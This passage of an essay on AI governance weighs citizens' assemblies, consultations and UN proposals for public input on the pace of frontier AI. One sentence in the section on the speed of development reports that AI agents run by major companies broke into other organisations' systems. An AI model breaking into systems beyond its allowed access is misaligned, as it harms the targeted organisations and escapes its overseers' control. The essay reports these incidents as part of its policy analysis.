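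Another reason to consult the public, according to Noema's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late*, is that AI companies build their products out of the public's information. That supports giving people a say in how companies use the information, and perhaps a share of the profits. The argument applies less to safety, because an accident could just as easily hurt someone who has never been online.

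AI safety rules mostly bind a handful of developers, so the premise's wording, "people whom a policy binds," would also give those companies the strongest claim to be heard. To include the public, the premise has to cover everyone a policy affects.

In *Who controls AI*, a set of written answers for an October conference, Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang (2026) is less concerned with who builds a model than with who deploys it, whether people can challenge its decisions and who takes responsibility for failures. Tang says on archive.tw that, for each category of AI system, Taiwan's digital ministry now consults the people it has harmed and sets with them the terms of its "social licence" to operate.

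Consulting people who have been harmed works for deepfake fraud, because a ministry can find the victims, but less well for a catastrophe that hasn't happened, since anyone could be a victim. Consulting only victims would also leave out people who stand to gain from AI, such as patients waiting for a drug it might help to discover.

### Whether a small sample can speak for everyone else

Calls for written comments leave out most people because respondents select themselves. Choosing participants by lottery corrects much of the resulting skew but still gives almost nobody a say. In a country with 40 million adults, each has about a 1 in 400,000 chance of a seat in an assembly of 100.

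In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that people who did not take part in a citizens' assembly have no good reason to defer to the few who did. Outsiders can't vote the members out. They also can't assume that the members still share their views, because deliberation is meant to let members change their minds.

Suppose 60 per cent of a country opposes licences for AI developers, and so do 60 of an assembly's 100 members when it first meets. Four weekends later, 60 members support licences. The assembly now disagrees with most of the public it was supposed to resemble. An outsider who opposes licences might have changed her mind if she had attended. But if no supporters became opponents, only 20 of the 60 original opponents switched, which suggests that she would probably have kept her view.

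Defenders of assemblies can point out that people often trust them. *Scaling Up?* (Germann, Marien and Muradova, 2022) cites research in which citizens tended to see assembly members as more like themselves than elected politicians are. But Lafont asks whether outsiders ought to defer to an assembly, and feeling similar to its members doesn't show that they should.

A better reply is that outsiders don't need to defer if the assembly explains its reasons. The woman who opposes licences can read why 20 people like her switched. If they learned something new about accidents, the same evidence may persuade her too, but if they merely found one speaker charming, she can ignore them. Lafont herself accepts assemblies that feed public debate in this way, but rejects using them to bypass it. On her view, a government that reports only "60 per cent of citizens supported licences" leaves out their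 reasons, which are the most useful part of the exercise.

In an account on archive.tw of Taiwan's assembly on false information, Tang says the one rule was that each table had to find something everyone there could live with: "Consent, if not consensus". The ministry's own report doesn't support this account, but the principle is still worth considering. Consent is a more modest aim than agreement and requires much less of outsiders, who may be willing to live with a rule they would never have chosen.

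Still, only the people at the table gave their consent. The rule also favours moderate proposals. Tang says the most drastic proposals never got past the table, and presents this as an advantage. If a participant believed that only a halt to some AI research could prevent a disaster, her proposal would fail whether or not she was right.

### Elected parliaments and their claim to decide

Some politicians think citizens' assemblies compete for authority that belongs to parliament. In DemNext's *Politics Without Politicians*, Landemore recalls a member of France's citizens' assembly on the end of life asking why it had less power than the earlier climate convention. The president of the National Assembly answered that the citizens reflected the country's diversity but had "no legitimacy to decide".

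There are good reasons for her position. Voters choose their legislators and can remove them. Legislators also have to fit AI policy together with taxes, defence and everything else, whereas an assembly on AI can recommend an expensive testing agency without having to find the money for it. These are strong objections to giving an assembly the final word, which most consultations don't do.

Winning an election gives a government the right to govern, but it doesn't show that the country chose its AI policy, because an election settles hundreds of questions with one vote. If 60 of 100 voters prefer Party A's tax policy, 35 prefer its AI policy, and all 100 vote on tax, Party A wins 60 to 40 even though 65 voters oppose its AI policy. This is a problem for a tougher version of the objection, which is that an elected government already has all the legitimacy it needs, so consulting is at best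 a courtesy.

Something like this may have happened in the United States. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026, in which between 55 and 77 per cent of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down, though the polls worded the question differently. The elected administration has rejected a slowdown. *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* (Frazier, 2026) notes that polling gives only broad indications of how people would judge competing proposals. Deliberation could supply the detail that elections and polls leave out.

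Parliament's authority also covers only the decisions it makes or delegates. Austin's main complaint is that a few executives and officials are settling important questions about AI in private meetings, without political accountability. Where that is true, having an elected legislature does little to make those decisions legitimate. The obvious remedy is for the legislature to take up those questions itself, and consultation could help it do so.

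### When consultation provides cover

The harshest critics think consultation can leave the public worse off than none. The Canadian groups that boycotted the 2025 sprint feared lending legitimacy to an outcome that was already settled, and Petit and Oleart accused Belgium's panel of "citizenwashing". Both worried that a government would cite people's participation as support for a decision that their answers could not have changed.

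Officials can do this without meaning to deceive anyone. A minister may sincerely want to hear from the public but have already signed the contracts. Digital tools make the problem easier to miss, because a busy website gives the impression that the public has influence. In *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, a 2025 essay series from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, Micah Sifry and Aaron Maniam warn that online platforms can generate engagement that has no real influence unless institutions commit to acting on it.

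A sceptical charity has two sensible reasons to take part in even a poor consultation. The first is that the consultation leaves evidence. Canada published the answers to its survey, which allowed journalists and academics to challenge the official summary. The second is that lobbyists will reach the minister whether or not the public gets a chance to. But the charity's participation doesn't entitle the minister to claim its support afterwards.

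A fair rule would let a government cite a consultation only in support of choices that participants could still have changed. If Canada's ministers had already decided to promote AI adoption, the consultation sprint could have lent some legitimacy to how they promoted it, but not to the decision itself.

### What experiments show about acceptance

Perceived legitimacy is a separate matter, and researchers have tested it experimentally.

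Germann and colleagues surveyed 1,309 Irish adults in December 2020 and January 2021. They chose Ireland because its government had convened several citizens' assemblies on prominent subjects such as abortion. Participants read about a plan to pay every adult €200 a week, which would be funded by higher taxes and replace most welfare benefits. They said whether they supported the plan, then read a fictional account of how the country decided on it.

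In the account, the researchers randomly varied whether a citizens' assembly recommended the plan, recommended against it or never met, and whether parliament or a referendum made the final decision. They always made that decision go against the participant's own view, because people who get what they want tend to find any procedure fair.

Participants then rated from 0 to 10 how fair the process was and how willing they were to accept the decision. These averages are calculated from the study's published regression results.

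| | No assembly | Assembly overruled | Assembly followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness, parliament decides | 4.7 | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| Fairness, referendum decides | 6.3 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Acceptance, parliament decides | 5.5 | 5.6 | 6.3 |
| Acceptance, referendum decides | 6.8 | 7.0 | 7.1 |

Averaged over both kinds of final decision, an assembly raised the fairness rating by 0.96 points when the decision followed its advice and by 0.45 when it didn't. Those are 37 and 17 per cent of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers vary. Acceptance rose by 0.58 points when the decision followed the advice and by 0.14 when it didn't, though the smaller rise could easily be due to chance. A referendum raised fairness by 1.47 points and acceptance by 1.15, more than an assembly did.

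Governments rarely hold referendums on AI, so the case most relevant to AI policy is the one in which politicians overrule an assembly. In that case, the gain in fairness was about 0.3 points, small enough to be due to chance. Overruling the assembly did no detectable harm either, which suggests that a government can convene an assembly and ignore it without hurting its standing with the public, at least the first time.

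Germann and colleagues suspect that repeatedly overruling recommendations might cause a backlash, but nobody had tested that. They do cite a Belgian experiment on transport policy, by van Dijk and Lefevere, in which overruling both recommendations reduced the benefit more than overruling one. Nobody had tested what happens when a government adopts a weakened version of a proposal or never replies, which are the usual outcomes in AI consultations.

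The benefit came from participants who distrusted politicians. Those with high trust gave about the same ratings whether or not an assembly had met. This suggests that assemblies may help reach disaffected voters, but may be less useful to a government whose critics mostly trust it but think it is wrong about AI.

The study's results are unavoidably ambiguous because the decision went against every participant. If politicians followed the assembly's advice, the assembly had also opposed the participant, and if they overruled it, the assembly had been on the participant's side. The higher ratings might therefore reflect respect for a government that listens, or losing might be easier to accept when a group of ordinary people has also disagreed with you. Participants didn't simply adopt the assembly's opinion, since they were equally likely to change their minds in every version of the story.

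The study also has more ordinary limitations. The sample favoured the payment plan much more than Irish voters did (71 per cent against 55). At the end, 40 per cent of participants could not correctly recall the final decision, although the results held up among those who remembered everything. Participants had also just read a description of an assembly, whereas about a third of Irish voters had never heard of their country's best-known one. In countries with less experience of assemblies, most people would probably not know enough about one for it to affect their opinion of a policy.

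A later experiment with 1,308 people suggests the make-up of the group matters too. Germann's *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs* tested how people react when an assembly does not mirror the population. According to PoliSciData's *When Mini-Publics Aren't Representative, Their Legitimacy Gains Vanish*, such an assembly loses the legitimacy it would otherwise gain. Taiwan's assembly might have won less public confidence if more people had known how highly educated its members were.

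### Why acceptance is not enough

The Irish results also show how far perceived legitimacy can differ from actual legitimacy. Participants learned whether the assembly's advice matched the final decision, but not whether the advice had changed anybody's mind. A government that had already decided could convene an assembly that was bound to agree, truthfully report that the advice matched the decision, and expect the same extra point for fairness.

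According to the description, members also heard from experts and discussed the issue at length. Readers could not tell whether the organisers had picked the experts to get a particular answer. Most citizens are in the same position with a real assembly. They read in the news that 60 people met for three weekends, but they can't inspect the briefing.

A rise in public acceptance doesn't show that a consultation was good, because a consultation used only as cover would also raise it. A careful assembly might change a law without raising public acceptance because no newspaper reported it, but the law would still have a better claim to be accepted. To find out whether its process worked, a ministry should check the premises one by one and treat the survey figures as information about publicity.

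### Hidden facts and moving targets

Consultation assumes that participants are well informed, which is especially difficult in AI safety because companies hold much of the evidence and some of it would be dangerous to share. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, defends assemblies in general but argues that working out why an AI system failed requires specialist knowledge that members don't usually have, and that giving it to them could create new risks. Assemblies are also poorly suited to emergencies, which may require a response long before an assembly could meet.

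Xiyue thinks assemblies are better placed to set limits in advance and to review afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. For example, an assembly could decide who may order a company to switch off a dangerous model, for how long, and what that official must publish within a week. The official could then act in an hour, and a different group of citizens could later judge whether the order stayed within the limits. Neither group would need to see the dangerous details, though the reviewers would have to trust whoever summarised them.

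The speed of AI development is a harder problem for consultation. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed in July 2026 by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, says that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. It warns of a real risk that capabilities will then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. An assembly that finished at the start of 2026 would have given its advice before AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other organisations' systems. Hendrix links these incidents to the industry's calls for a slower pace.

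Recommendations stay useful longer if they describe conditions rather than particular models. "Companies should test this year's chatbots for bias" may be useless in 18 months. "If outside testers find that a model can break into other organisations' computers, its developer must not release it until they have confirmed a fix" will apply to models that don't exist yet. The second recommendation still depends on testers who can detect the ability, and it doesn't cover dangers that nobody has thought of. A government could keep the same members on call for a year and ask them to reconsider after a major incident, which would cost much less than starting again.

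### An independent assembly to set the pace

The remaining problem is that AI policy made in one country affects people in others. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) were already promoting assemblies on AI chosen by lottery in June 2023, in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*. Patel and Wilson (2025) hoped that a global assembly could bring the interests of people and the planet into a contest between states, in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*

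Landemore and Tang made the most ambitious proposal on 23 September 2026, when their essay *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) called for a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. Eleven days earlier, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called for slower AI development, and Altman had agreed within hours. Landemore and Tang argue that the race will continue anyway, because each company fears its rivals and each government fears the other's companies.

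They compare this to a "stag hunt". Hunters who work together can catch a stag and eat well, but if one of them leaves to chase a hare, the stag escapes. Nobody prefers the hare. A hunter settles for it only when he stops trusting the others. Some invented payoffs for one country show how this works:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We slow down | 10 | 0 |
| We race | 6 | 6 |

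If *p* is the chance that the rival slows down, slowing down is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 6. The country should slow down if *p* is more than 0.6. It needs only good evidence that its rival is slowing down too, not a world government to force it. Landemore and Tang say this requires verification and a witness all sides believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators employee-like access. But evaluators that the companies engage, using the companies' own risk thresholds, won't reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government.

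The argument depends heavily on the number in the bottom-left corner, which is the value of racing ahead of a rival that has slowed down. If it is 12 instead of 6, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, and no witness can change that. President Trump seems to see the contest this way. According to Hendrix, he told reporters in September, "Whoever wins AI, wins." Landemore and Tang reply that a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. They may well be right, but an assembly's assurances are useful only to a government that believes this.

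It is also unclear whether randomly chosen citizens would make good witnesses, for the reasons Xiyue gives. They could more plausibly choose the risk thresholds that technical evaluators then apply. That would fix the weakness Landemore and Tang identify in the present arrangement, and the public's claim to a say is strongest on how much risk is acceptable.

"Pace" would also need defining. In a Japanese television interview, Tang says that safe uses such as translation should keep accelerating, and that only the least understood kinds of AI should lose computing power, which should go to safer areas (Tang 2026, *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary*). An assembly would therefore have to decide which systems belong in which group and who may check.

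Governments would find it hard to use an assembly that none of them controls to make their decisions look legitimate, but none has promised to act on its findings. Nor can such an assembly be wholly independent in practice. Organisers could hardly select members by lottery in China without official permission, and those members might not feel free to disagree with their government.

Landemore had put forward a different plan a month earlier, which she considers second best but faster. It has three stages:

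- Companies with enormous audiences, such as OpenAI, Google and Meta, use their AI models to ask the world's public what it wants from AI and what it should never do. This could produce a draft within months.
- People from different countries discuss and correct the draft online, with AI facilitators.
- Local and national assemblies, ideally combined with referendums, feed into a global assembly that can approve, change or replace the text. Landemore sees the UN as its natural convener.

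Landemore concedes that a text AI models compiled from an unrepresentative part of humanity would have "limited legitimacy", and that the models tend to flatten the world's moral differences. Her defence is that many democratic constitutions began by excluding women, and later generations corrected them without starting again. This precedent is uncomfortable because the excluded women had every reason to object. The correction also took generations, and Landemore proposed the plan because she thinks there may be very little time.

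The first stage also relies on the same companies from which the September proposal requires independence. The two plans are compatible if the companies only gather opinions and an independent assembly decides what to do with them. Even then, courts could not enforce the finished text. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments regularly violate, though ignoring it does some damage to their reputations.

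### The Citizens' Track at the United Nations

A less ambitious scheme would include citizens in existing talks. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* that in August 2025 the UN General Assembly established an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, to assess evidence, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in which countries look for common ground. The first Dialogue took place in July 2026. Campaigners want future ones to include a Citizens' Track, a permanent route for the public's views.

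In *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Davies asked the organisers of the 2026 meeting to display the findings of existing public discussions on AI and to let citizens' groups question experts by live video. He also wanted the Scientific Panel to look for gaps in the evidence on public attitudes. The Dialogue would then name questions that needed wider discussion, and communities around the world would hold assemblies on them and report back in 2027.

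For the longer term, Davies proposes a transnational civic assembly with fixed "docking points" in the UN's timetable, such as a chance to influence the agenda beforehand and a place on the main programme. The scheme would also record how public input had shaped the talks and report this to the participants. This record is the most valuable element, because without it 193 governments could easily use the assembly to claim they had listened to the public when they had not.

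Davies has some evidence that scattered local discussions can change policy. In 2025 England's education ministry supported a project in which teachers used a common toolkit to discuss generative AI with more than 1,000 students over six weeks. He says this led to changes in the government's standards for AI in schools. But the same ministry had commissioned the work and controlled the standards. The Global Dialogue has no comparable power over AI companies, so a citizen's idea would need support from diplomats and then a national legislature before it affected any AI model.

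Representation is even harder at this scale. A recent global assembly linked to the COP30 climate talks had 100 participants, or about one for every 80 million people, so most countries had nobody. Lafont's objection is strong here because a farmer in Malawi has little reason to defer to a member from Brazil she has never heard of. Community assemblies would involve many more people, but they organise themselves, so their participants are self-selected. The UN could combine the two by using community assemblies to collect experiences and a body chosen by lottery to weigh them.

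The Citizens' Track was still a campaign in September 2026, with no official place in the UN talks. Its website, Citizens' Track on AI, lists about 30 supporting organisations, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the body behind the global climate assembly. Connected by Data, the British group for which Davies wrote his submission, was its interim secretariat. The campaign had launched a white paper around the July meeting, and on 31 July it sent in recommendations for the next Dialogue. In September it was holding workshops online and in San Francisco and Washington to design a toolkit for community assemblies. People in countries without a large AI industry, who now have the least influence over AI companies, would have to wait until at least 2027 for a formal hearing.
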